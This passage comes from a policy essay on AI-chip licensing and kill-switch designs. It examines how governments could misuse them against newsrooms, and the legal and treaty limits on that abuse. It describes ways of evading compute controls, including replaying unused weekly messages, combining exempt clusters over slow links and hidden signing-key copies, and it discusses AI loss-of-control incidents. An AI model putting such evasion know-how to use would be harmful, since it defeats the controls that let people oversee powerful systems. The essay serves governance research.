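The request also came from a foreign government and concerned a whole country, whereas the danger to a newspaper comes from its own government. ICANN offers no protection against that danger, because the address system uses bulk licensing, with ICANN managing the .ru entry and a registry inside Russia managing the names under it. If the Russian authorities had a newspaper's name removed from .ru, the root zone would not change.

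### Who controls the custodian

An international custodian would also have to be located in some country, whose government could interfere with it. The two sites that store the root zone's master key are in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and PTI's contract requires it to do its main work in the United States. The officers come from many countries but have to enter the United States to do their job. The US government could interfere by refusing them visas or getting a court order against ICANN, a California nonprofit. There is no sign that it has tried. But a key that could stop a rival's data centers would be worth much more to a government than one that certifies internet addresses, so a government might try to interfere with that key's custodian.

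A chip custodian could keep its key shares in several countries, so that a raid in one of them would not capture enough shares to issue licenses. This protects against force, but not against collusion. If three of five keyholders belong to the same alliance and vote together, a three-signature rule lets the alliance decide alone who gets a license. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three blocs, even a majority rule would let two of them coerce the third.

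Keyholders might also trade favors. A government that wants a newspaper's license refused can offer to overlook another government's treatment of a troublesome cloud company. Each would be giving up something it cares little about. The one-signature rule makes such a trade harder because every keyholder would have to withhold its signature, and any of them could decide to sign, whether on principle or out of spite.

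If a foreign state signed a license over the host government's objection, the ministry could call it foreign interference, with some justification, since that state would be keeping equipment running that the national authority wanted stopped. The ministry could also present the license as proof that the newspaper was working for that state. An editor might prefer to let the servers shut down rather than be publicly rescued by the country's main rival.

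Many governments would object to foreign keyholders because their hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces would depend on signatures from abroad. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case involving updates to the chips' rules, in which one state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. The same could happen with licenses if each state had a veto. Under the one-signature rule, a state on the list could always license its own chips. The great powers might therefore accept the rule, but the treaty would then hardly bind them.

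Smaller countries would have to rely on others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one place among the approvers of new rules, and a treaty could set up the same arrangement for licenses. A newspaper in one of these countries might then need the support of only one of several governments to get a license. Its own government would see this as a loss of control, and the governments that most want to silence a newspaper would have the most reason to stay out of the treaty.

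A country that doesn't make advanced chips may not be free to refuse foreign custody of the keys, because the states that do could make it a condition of sale. This custody would give a newspaper there some protection from its own minister. But the newspaper would lose its computing power, along with everyone else in the country, if the government had a dispute with the keyholders.

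## Chip designs that leave no room to single out a user

If one license message is valid for every chip, a ministry can't withhold it from one newspaper alone. Several researchers have proposed chips that would work this way, or that would limit or remove the ability to disable them remotely. Each proposal protects users by giving up some power to enforce a treaty.

### One weekly message for every chip

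Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an all-or-nothing switch for industrial AI hardware in *d/acc* (2025). A trusted chip would let the hardware run only if it received weekly signatures from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so the bodies could not use them to shut off one user's chips and leave the rest running.

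In Petrie's 2025 design, each license works on only one part of one chip, whereas Buterin's message would not identify its recipient. If the message consisted of the week number and three signatures of 64 bytes each, a common size, the signatures would come to 384 characters in hexadecimal. A newsroom could copy the message from a website, take it down over the phone from a friend abroad, or get it from the rival paper. To keep it from the newsroom, the ministry would have to keep it from everyone the newsroom could ask.

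Buterin doesn't explain how a chip would reject an old message. The chip would probably need a reliable clock. If it only checked that it had not used a message before, an owner could leave chips switched off for a year and then run them on the 52 unused weekly messages during a shutdown.

The signers could also cheat by announcing a shutdown, signing the week's message anyway and secretly giving it to a favored army. Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Once the message was public, it would restart everyone's chips, not just the army's.

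The switch can't single out a violator either. Suppose the world has 10 million of these chips and a rogue developer is using 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. The three bodies could stop the run only by stopping the other 9,990,000 chips as well. Even then, the run would continue until the current week's message expired.

Buterin had a different purpose. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people could prepare for dangerous AI. He would rather start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, and would add the switch only if liability seemed too weak.

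Probably no one would use such a switch except in an obvious emergency. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a full-chip kill switch as the bluntest mechanism available and a complete shutdown as too drastic, because many threats don't require one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. A worldwide shutdown would disrupt far more. The US order against Anthropic took only two models away from everyone, and it lasted 18 days. A developer planning a moderately dangerous training run could reasonably bet that three international bodies would not stop the world's AI chips over it.

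A shutdown could also happen too easily. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could stop every chip by doing nothing, whether because it had seen a dangerous AI or because an internal dispute kept it from acting.

Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. An all-or-nothing switch makes exemptions difficult. Buterin considers this an advantage, but it might also lead governments to reject the switch. A state that makes its own chips could order some without the switch, and inspectors would then have to find them. Buterin also concedes that the switch would be a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

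### The same rules on every chip

Chips that all enforce the same rules could stop a violator without stopping everyone else. In the original vision for FlexHEGs, which Petrie and colleagues credit to their coauthor David "davidad" Dalrymple, chips would apply an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves, without sending anything to any authority. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no update could require chips to start reporting to the government.

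Chips could, for example, enforce a limit on training. Each chip attaches a signed receipt to its results stating how many operations went into them, and the next chip adds its own receipt. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, and three groups of chips have contributed 4, 3 and 2 × 10^23 to a model, for a total of 9 × 10^23. If the developer tries to merge in another result that took 2 × 10^23 operations, the chips refuse because the total would be 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The developer can still use the chips for other work. A newsroom that only runs finished models would never approach the limit, and it would not have to file an application that an official could lose.

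Petrie and colleagues judge this vision infeasible, at least for early versions of the technology. Chips can't detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a chip to test them when a developer is trying to cheat. Authorities would therefore need some information from users. The vision also requires essentially flawless software and tamper protection, and nobody could justifiably trust a new technology that much. Inspectors would have to examine some chips, and they would need a registry of owners and locations to find them, which a hostile ministry would also want.

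Restricting future rules is also difficult. Programmers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then build the definitions into a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct later. Even if this were possible, the people who set the rules might not want to limit themselves. Governments might also see binding rules inside their chips as a violation of their sovereignty.

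A rule that applies to everyone can still target a particular group. Aarne and Petrie warn that states with enough votes could throttle a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. A government that wrote the rules for its own territory could target a profession or a region in the same way. It might restrict searches of more than a million scanned pages a day, supposedly to prevent espionage, which would affect few organizations besides newsrooms with leaked documents. It could also throttle the main AI model for a regional language. Chips might recognize the model by a digital fingerprint of its files.

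However, users could see such a rule, because FlexHEG firmware is supposed to be open source. The newsroom's lawyers could read the rule and show a judge whom it affects, which is much easier than proving that a license was late for political reasons. If every major state had to approve the rule, the minister would also need several foreign governments to agree.

Rules that depend on guessing what a job is would be harder to challenge. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes software that would classify work by signs such as power consumption, memory use and traffic between chips. The software would sometimes flag permitted work, and the chips' owner might not want to reveal that work to prove the software wrong. The paper suggests that the owner could instead reproduce the mistake with a different permitted job. This could help a newsroom protect its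 sources if it had an engineer who could do this and officials accepted the result.

Compulsory updates would also bring back a shared off-switch. To make owners adopt new rules, Aarne and Petrie propose that each version expire, perhaps after three months, and that any chip without the next one lock. Since every chip would get the same update, the signers couldn't use it to cut off one newspaper, but a dispute among them could lock every chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting one signer, or a majority, extend the current version.

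Another proposed design is a "ratchet," under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect a newsroom from new restrictions, but the first set of rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers nobody had yet discovered, and nobody could force owners to fix security flaws.

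### An allowance that never expires

If a treaty does use licenses, a baseline allowance can limit the harm of losing one. The chip would always permit some computation, even after its license expired, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights." A ministry could still refuse the newsroom a license or let its license expire before an election, but the newsroom could continue some of its work.

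One design allows any work on a small enough cluster. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the FlexHEG interim report, describes chips that normally exchange data with one another only very slowly. An owner who wants a faster connection asks a group of chips to form a cluster. The chips check that they agree on the members and that their combined computing speed is below a set limit. They can then exchange data quickly with each other, but only slowly with anything outside the cluster. The limit on outside data exchange could apply to the average over several days, so that the owner could still load a large model quickly at the start of a job.

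To form a cluster, the chips need one another's public keys. *Technical Options* describes two versions of the procedure, one in which the chips request the keys and permission to connect from an outside authority, and one in which they look up the keys in a table they already store. A baseline allowance would need the stored table, because an authority that had to approve every cluster could refuse the newsroom's cluster.

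Choosing a safe limit is also hard. The interim report suggests setting it low enough that nobody could practically combine many exempt clusters for a dangerous training run, or matching it to the unrestricted computing power people can get anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers typically spread training across thousands of chips, so a limit of around a hundred chips might be effective.

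But developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The machines in one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the long-term value of cluster limits "increasingly questionable" for this reason. A mistake in the baseline would also be very hard to correct, because owners could refuse any update that reduced what they were allowed to do. Designers would therefore have to anticipate years of progress in training methods and get the software right the first time.

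The other version permits particular jobs at any scale. An authority signs a job, such as running one AI model with its safeguards in place, and every chip accepts that job from then on. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that run finished models might never need a license. Only people doing other work, such as developing new models, would have to apply for one.

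The authority would have to be very sure before signing, because it couldn't withdraw its approval if someone later found that the model could help make a weapon. If a single state could sign, it might approve its own forbidden project. A ministry could also show favoritism by approving the translation model its friends use but never approving the document-search model investigative reporters prefer. But it couldn't approve a model for only one newspaper, since the signature would work on every chip.

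### What 16 chips could still do

The value of a small-cluster allowance depends on its size. One example is the MIRI draft's threshold of sixteen H100s, though a real allowance might be larger or smaller.

Llama 3 405B, a large AI model that anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so, as *Mechanisms to Verify* notes, the model can't run at this precision on a server with eight H100s. It would fit on 16, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total.

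Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), or 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token. If the 16 chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, which is roughly 10^15 operations per second each, they could process about 4,900 tokens a second. At 700 tokens to a page, this is about 600,000 pages a day, so a newsroom could go through ten million leaked pages in 16 or 17 days. Transcription needs much smaller models and would run faster. The hypothetical news company, which owns 24 chips, could divide them into clusters of 16 and eight and keep using them all.

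An AI developer with 16 chips would be far more restricted. At full speed, the chips perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an older language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which would take these chips 58 weeks. They would need about 19 years to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer could still adapt existing models, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, which for BLOOM would be at most about four days.

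However, the allowance limits the size of each cluster, not the number a company can own. A company with 10,000 chips could form 625 clusters of 16, put a copy of a finished model on each and keep serving customers without a license. The allowance would therefore protect AI services as well as newsrooms, but it would also leave the company with enough chips for a large training run if it could coordinate them over slow connections. To limit the number of clusters per owner, a treaty would again need a registry of who owned which chips.

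### Proof without an off-switch

An agreement could also rely on verification alone. Chips would produce signed evidence of what they had computed, and governments would use it to show each other that they were complying. Nobody could disable a chip remotely. If a state cheated or stopped providing evidence, the rest would have to retaliate in other ways. Aarne and Petrie expect these to include abandoning the restrictions.

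With no license to refuse or delay, a ministry could not use the chips to deny computing power to a newspaper or a region. A government could still misuse the evidence, for example by requiring every data center to account for its computations and then fining a newspaper for a gap in its records. But the newspaper's chips would keep running while it challenged the fine in court, which licensing would not guarantee.

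This protection would end if someone added an off-switch. *Technical Options* says modified firmware might make existing chips require occasional authorization, and regulators could withhold renewal until auditors had received evidence of compliance. The evidence would then become part of a license application. Petrie and colleagues think chips without forced updates would best preserve the spirit of the original FlexHEG vision, but a government could still order owners to install the modified firmware.

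Verification can't stop a terrorist group that doesn't fear punishment or a state strong enough to resist it. Verification also leaves every chip able to do forbidden work, so if the agreement collapsed, developers could immediately start dangerous training runs on all the computing power they had accumulated while it was in force.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. In the model, the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the side that cheats first otherwise wins with probability p, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × p. This exceeds the agreement's value of 1 only if p is above about 0.74.

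With verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating, so p might stay close to 0.5, and cheating would be worth only about 0.68. But if the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them would be racing rivals whose chips still obeyed them. Its chance of winning could be much higher, so an agreement with weaker enforcement might last longer.

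The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning has a value of 2, cheating is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.56. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge can make cheating look less tempting than it would be.

### How the designs compare

None of these designs is ready for a treaty. *Technical Options* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading chips, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Software could provide some verification sooner by using the security features of existing chips, but it probably wouldn't withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the chips.

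| Design | Can an authority target a firm? | Can it target a region? | Response to a violator | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message for every chip | No | No | Stop every chip or none | Needs research and development |
| Common rules on the chip | Only through a rule that burdens its type of work | Only through a rule that burdens work typical of the region | The chip blocks the forbidden job | Original vision infeasible for now |
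| Baseline allowance | Yes, but only above the allowance | Yes, but only above the allowance | Cut the violator back to the allowance | Cluster limits built into chips are speculative |
| Verification only | Not through the chips | Not through the chips | Retaliation by other states | Inspections possible now; secure proofs from chips need research |

Only common rules could automatically stop a lone violator's forbidden work without letting an official switch off a particular user. They are also the most technically ambitious design. A treaty could instead rely on verification in normal times and keep Buterin's switch for a worldwide emergency. Dealing with a single rogue data center would then usually mean asking the host government to send the police.

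None of the four designs stops a government from seizing hardware. Police can remove a newsroom's servers even if every chip in them is allowed to run.

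## Legal limits on a national licensing authority

If licensing stays national, a mistreated operator has to rely mainly on the law. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie recommend that states limit any agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. They don't say what the protections should be, but judges have reviewed licensing officials' decisions for decades, and four of their rulings cover much of what a ministry could do to a newspaper.

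### Criteria without reasons, and reasons without criteria

Meltex, an Armenian company, ran the independent television channel A1+, which lost its frequency in April 2002. In 2003 the company bid for seven other frequencies. The president appointed all nine members of the national broadcasting commission, which rejected every bid. When Meltex asked why, the commission replied that the company "was not selected as the best organisation." An Armenian court held that naming the winner was enough explanation for the losing bidders.

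The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court and hears complaints against European states, disagreed in *Case of Meltex Ltd and Mesrop Movsesyan v. Armenia* (June 17, 2008). It found Armenia's criteria, such as the applicant's technical capacity and the professional level of its staff, precise enough. But the licensing commission voted by awarding points, which it never explained, so nobody could tell how it had applied the criteria. The court ruled that a licensing procedure in which the authority gives no reasons for its decisions does not adequately protect freedom of expression against arbitrary interference. A chip licensing authority that gave each applicant only a risk score would have the same problem.

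The city of Lakewood, Ohio, required publishers to get an annual permit from the mayor to put newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the city had set no criteria, and the mayor could add any conditions that seemed "necessary and reasonable." The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the newspaper by four votes to three. The majority pointed out that the mayor could deny a permit just by writing that it was "not in the public interest." Without criteria, a judge can't easily tell an honest refusal from censorship, and a newspaper with little money might support the mayor instead of suing. The majority also worried about renewals, because an official who renews a permit every year can guess what a newspaper will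 print from what it has already printed. An official who renewed chip licenses would have the same opportunity every month.

American courts might not give chip owners the same protection. The Lakewood majority allowed the newspaper to sue before anyone had refused it a permit, partly because the rule dealt specifically with newspapers. It said that a general law, such as one on building permits, is usually too blunt a tool for censorship, so a publisher has to wait for actual misuse before suing. A judge might well compare a chip licensing law to building permits, since it would also apply to banks and carmakers. A newspaper could reply that a chip license, unlike a building permit, would have to be renewed every month.

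The majority thought that if the newspaper had to wait, the official's treatment of everyone else would give courts a standard for judging the refusal. That helps only if the newspaper can find out what that treatment was.

### One company out of 91

In November 2002 Megadat.com, then the largest internet provider in Moldova, moved its headquarters from one of its offices to another. It told the tax authorities but didn't ask the telecommunications regulator to change the address on its licenses. The regulator had learned the new address by May 2003, when Megadat applied for a third license, but it issued that license with the old address.

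In September 2003 the regulator warned 91 companies that had failed to pay a fee or report a change of address, and gave them ten days to comply. Only 32 did, including Megadat. On Friday, October 3, the regulator asked Megadat for more information. On Monday, October 6, without waiting for an answer, it declared the company's licenses invalid. The 59 companies that had ignored the warning got three-month suspensions.

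Megadat had missed the original deadline for reporting its new address, and Moldova's courts considered little else. On March 16, 2004, the state telephone company offered Megadat's customers a free connection. The next day, it cut off Megadat's internet connection and the power to Megadat's equipment on the telephone company's premises. Megadat closed and sold its assets.

On April 8, 2008, in *Case of Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moldova had violated the company's right to property. The government couldn't name any actual harm from the wrong address, or show that any company in a similar position had been treated the same way. The regulator had acted inconsistently and had decided without hearing the company. Businesses that publish nothing could use this ruling because it concerned property rather than speech.

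As in the Klubrádió case, the judges could reach this result without establishing a motive. IPN's *ECHR finds Moldova guilty of discriminating company* calls Megadat's chairman a Social Democrat, but the judges made no finding about politics. They relied on the minutes of the regulator's meetings, which recorded what had happened to the other 90 companies. Without those minutes, Megadat would have looked like any other company that lost its license for breaking a rule.

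### A deadline for the censor

Both European judgments came more than four years after the refusals. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with delay in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema operator had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it, but a court convicted him.

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, decided on March 1, 1965, the Supreme Court reversed a film exhibitor's conviction and set three conditions for film licensing. First, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Second, the censor must license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and any restriction before the ruling may only preserve the status quo, for as short a time as possible. Third, the courts must decide promptly. In one Maryland case, the first court ruling had taken four months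 and the final ruling for the film, on appeal, six months. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack*, the Court later ruled that 50 to 57 days was too long for the administrative steps before a case reached court.

Preserving the existing situation until a judge has ruled would mean renewing the license for a newsroom's chips, because they are already running. A film censor, by contrast, can keep an unlicensed film off the screen for a few days, because it is not yet showing. American courts might not apply a rule about films to a law against dangerous AI, but the drafters of a treaty could adopt it.

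### A model clause

A treaty clause based on these rulings might read as follows:

1. **Criteria.** The licensing authority may refuse or restrict a license only on grounds that it published at least 90 days earlier, that concern a danger named in this treaty, and that apply to every operator.
2. **Deadline.** An operator may apply 15 days before its license expires. The authority must decide within 10 days. A request for more information does not extend this period.
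3. **Silence.** If the authority misses the deadline, the license renews for a full term on the same conditions.
4. **Reasons.** Before refusing, the authority must hear the operator and allow it to correct minor faults. A refusal must state the ground, the evidence and the name of the responsible official.
5. **Appeal.** If the operator appeals before the license expires, the license stays valid until a court rules. The authority must prove its case. If it loses, it may not refuse a later renewal on the same facts.
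6. **Emergency.** The authority may stop chips immediately only if it has specific evidence that someone is using them, or is about to use them, for a computation that this treaty forbids. The order ends after seven days unless a judge who has heard the operator extends it.

The rule on silence goes further than any of the four rulings. Under it, a ministry could not hold up a disfavored firm by taking 20 days to answer, because the license would renew after 10. But the rule conflicts with how the chips work, because a chip will stop unless somebody signs a message for it, even if a treaty declares its license renewed.

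Under Petrie's 2024 design, the ministry could sign a reserve license for every chip in advance and deposit it with a court. The 2025 design rules out advance signing, so someone other than the ministry would need a signing key. A court registry could hold this key and sign a license whenever an operator showed a dated receipt for its application and the ministry had recorded no decision. The registry could also keep the chips running during an appeal. Manufacturers would have to build the registry's public key into the chips from the start.

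The clause would also benefit violators. Suppose the news company's 24 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second at full speed. During a 200-day appeal, they could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the 10^25 above which EU law presumes a systemic risk. But 1,000 such chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25. A treaty could let small clusters continue all their work during an appeal and limit large ones to running finished models, if inspectors or the chips themselves could enforce the difference.

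### A 30-day license and a 200-day appeal

Suppose the news company's 30-day license expires on June 30. The company applies on June 15, and on June 25 the ministry refuses, citing an undeclared server. The company goes to court the next day. If the judges take 200 days, as the Washington court did with Anthropic's case, they will rule on January 12.

Without the clause, the company's chips would be off for more than six months, even if it won. The ruling would also concern a license that would have expired in July anyway, so the ministry could comply and still refuse the next application on the same evidence. The clause prevents this by applying a ruling to later renewals. With the clause, the chips would run until January 12, unless the ministry persuaded a judge that there was an emergency.

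| Proceeding | Days from filing to ruling | Length in 30-day licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's request to suspend the Pentagon's designation | 28 | 0.9 |
| Megadat's case in Moldova's courts | 131 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic's main case in Washington | 200 | 6.7 |
| Megadat's case at the European Court of Human Rights | 1,400 | 46.7 |

A deadline for the court should leave the operator enough time to prepare, because a faster hearing does not always help. At the regulator's request, a Moldovan appeals court held Megadat's hearing two weeks earlier than planned. Megadat's lawyer had to be in another court at that time and asked for a postponement, but the judges dismissed the case in his absence.

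Extending a license during an appeal gives extra time only to operators who are willing to defend themselves in court. States could instead issue licenses that last longer than a typical appeal, but a 200-day license would give every violator 200 days, including those with no case to bring. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out a related problem. If chips need a new license only every three months, their owners can ignore new rules for that long.

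### Proving which licenses the authority has issued

An operator who suspects favoritism needs to know what the authority has signed for others. But the authority would find it harder to prove that it did not issue a license than to prove that it did. *Technical Options* suggests that proving the authority has not signed an update to the chips' rules would probably require evidence from the hardware of every device that contains the signing key.

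The same method could work for licenses. Each signing device would keep a count of its signatures that nobody could reset. If the devices had made 50,000 signatures and the authority had disclosed 49,000 licenses, inspectors would know that 1,000 were undisclosed. This check would fail if the authority had a hidden copy of the key. Petrie's advice to keep backups in several places makes a hidden copy harder to rule out, since every backup would also have to be checked.

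Such a count would reassure foreign governments that chips reported lost were not receiving licenses. A public log of applications would be more useful to a newspaper. It would list the date of each application, the date and result of the decision, and the ground for any refusal. Operators would receive a signed receipt when they applied, so they could prove it if the ministry left their application out of the log.

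Suppose the log shows that one in ten monthly renewals is late, but the newspaper's were late in 5 months out of 12. If delays were random, the chance of at least 5 late renewals would be about 0.4 percent. That is suspicious, but among 1,000 operators, about four would have such a record by chance. The newspaper's case would be stronger if the delays began after a particular article, or if the ministry could not explain them.

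A public log would also expose the operators. Leaving out their names might not be enough, because a city may have only one operator with 24 chips. Competitors could see a company's chip count grow before it announced a product. Hackers and foreign intelligence services could use the log to find data centers worth attacking, including those of newsrooms that hold leaked documents.

The ministry could instead publish a hash of each entry, a short code computed from the entry's contents. Any later change would produce a different hash, so the ministry couldn't secretly rewrite its records. Each entry would need to include a random number, or outsiders could guess the contents and check their guesses against the hash. Each operator could verify its own entry, and a judge could order the ministry to disclose the others. But journalists and researchers could no longer compare entries themselves.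 A reasonable compromise would be to publish average waiting times for groups of similar operators and keep individual entries for courts and treaty inspectors, although an average could still hide one badly treated newspaper.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, addresses some of these questions for AI services rather than chip licenses. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), this was days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, though the government could change these definitions.

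Lieu argues that the June order against Anthropic shows why the law is necessary. The government had to improvise with a trade rule that defined no risk thresholds and offered no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* that Lieu posted, however, gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could range from suspending one user to shutting down the whole system, and it would have to be proportionate.

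The Secretary must also find that a "covered incident" has occurred, a requirement that is less clear. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The loss-of-control definition doesn't require any harm, so an official could probably apply it to many ordinary malfunctions.

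Review of an order would be fast but weak. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges, and that court took 200 days over Anthropic's case. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown, could face fines of up to $360 million.

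It makes sense for an emergency order to take effect immediately, because an AI system that is out of control can't be left running during months of litigation. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons. The Secretary would have to report the determination to Congress, which is an improvement on the June order. The public might learn less, because nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws.

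Customers would have even less protection. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such a suspension if it was proportionate. The company would have to notify the user as far as practicable, but only the company could use the bill's appeal procedure. A newspaper that lost its account would have to rely on the company to appeal or find a remedy in other laws.

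*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that officials look for the least disruptive measure that would stop an incident. It notes that an intervention can disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data center. Following this advice would limit harm to bystanders, but the narrowest measures are also the most useful for selective denial. Officials should therefore have to justify their choice of target as well as the size of the measure.

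In August, Lieu called for the bill to pass in 2026, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By October 5, it had cosponsors from both parties, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk showed no roll-call votes. On November 12, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

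### When the courts are captured

The main objection to all these limits is that they are least effective in the countries where people especially need them. A government that controls its judges can ignore the model clause, or have a court rule every seven days that an emergency exists.

Courts can also fail without being politically controlled. In the Meltex case, the European judges found no evidence that politics had influenced the Armenian courts, which had read a vague law in the regulator's favor. In Moldova, one Supreme Court judge dissented and wanted a new hearing for Megadat, but the majority never addressed the claim of discrimination. Explicit rules on reasons and deadlines would probably help judges like these, who apply the law narrowly but honestly, but they would do little to sway a judge who takes orders from the minister.

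Outsiders could still act on a documented breach. The day after Megadat lost its connection, seven embassies and the local missions of the Council of Europe, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank publicly urged Moldova to reconsider. They could respond so quickly because the facts were already on record. Megadat closed anyway, but six months later Moldova changed the rule to let the regulator impose a milder penalty for an outdated address, which may have helped other companies.

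International courts offer slow and limited compensation, which a government might be willing to pay to silence a newspaper before an election. Meltex received 20,000 euros plus costs, and the judges rejected its claim for lost income. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, issued its resolution on *Case of Meltex Ltd and Movsesyan against Armenia* (2011) three years after the ruling. Megadat claimed 12.5 million euros, but in *Case of Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2011) the judges accepted the government's offer of 120,000 euros plus costs, more than seven years after the company lost its licenses.

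The parties to a chip treaty could have better tools. A treaty body could accept a complaint as soon as a ministry missed its deadline, without requiring the newspaper to go through the national courts first. The European judges refused to consider Meltex's claim that the commission was politically biased because the company had not raised it in Armenia. A foreign supplier could delay new shipments, but this would also hurt other buyers in the country and cost the supplier money. If the treaty gave the supplier or the treaty body a reserve signing key, the key holder could license the newspaper's 24 chips until the dispute was over. The government could still cut off the newspaper's electricity, but it would have to do so openly.

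Outsiders could enforce some parts of the clause more easily than others. A treaty body could establish that the ministry had missed a deadline from the date on a receipt and the absence of a decision. But if the ministry answered on time and accused the newspaper of hiding a server, someone would have to search for the server to check the accusation.
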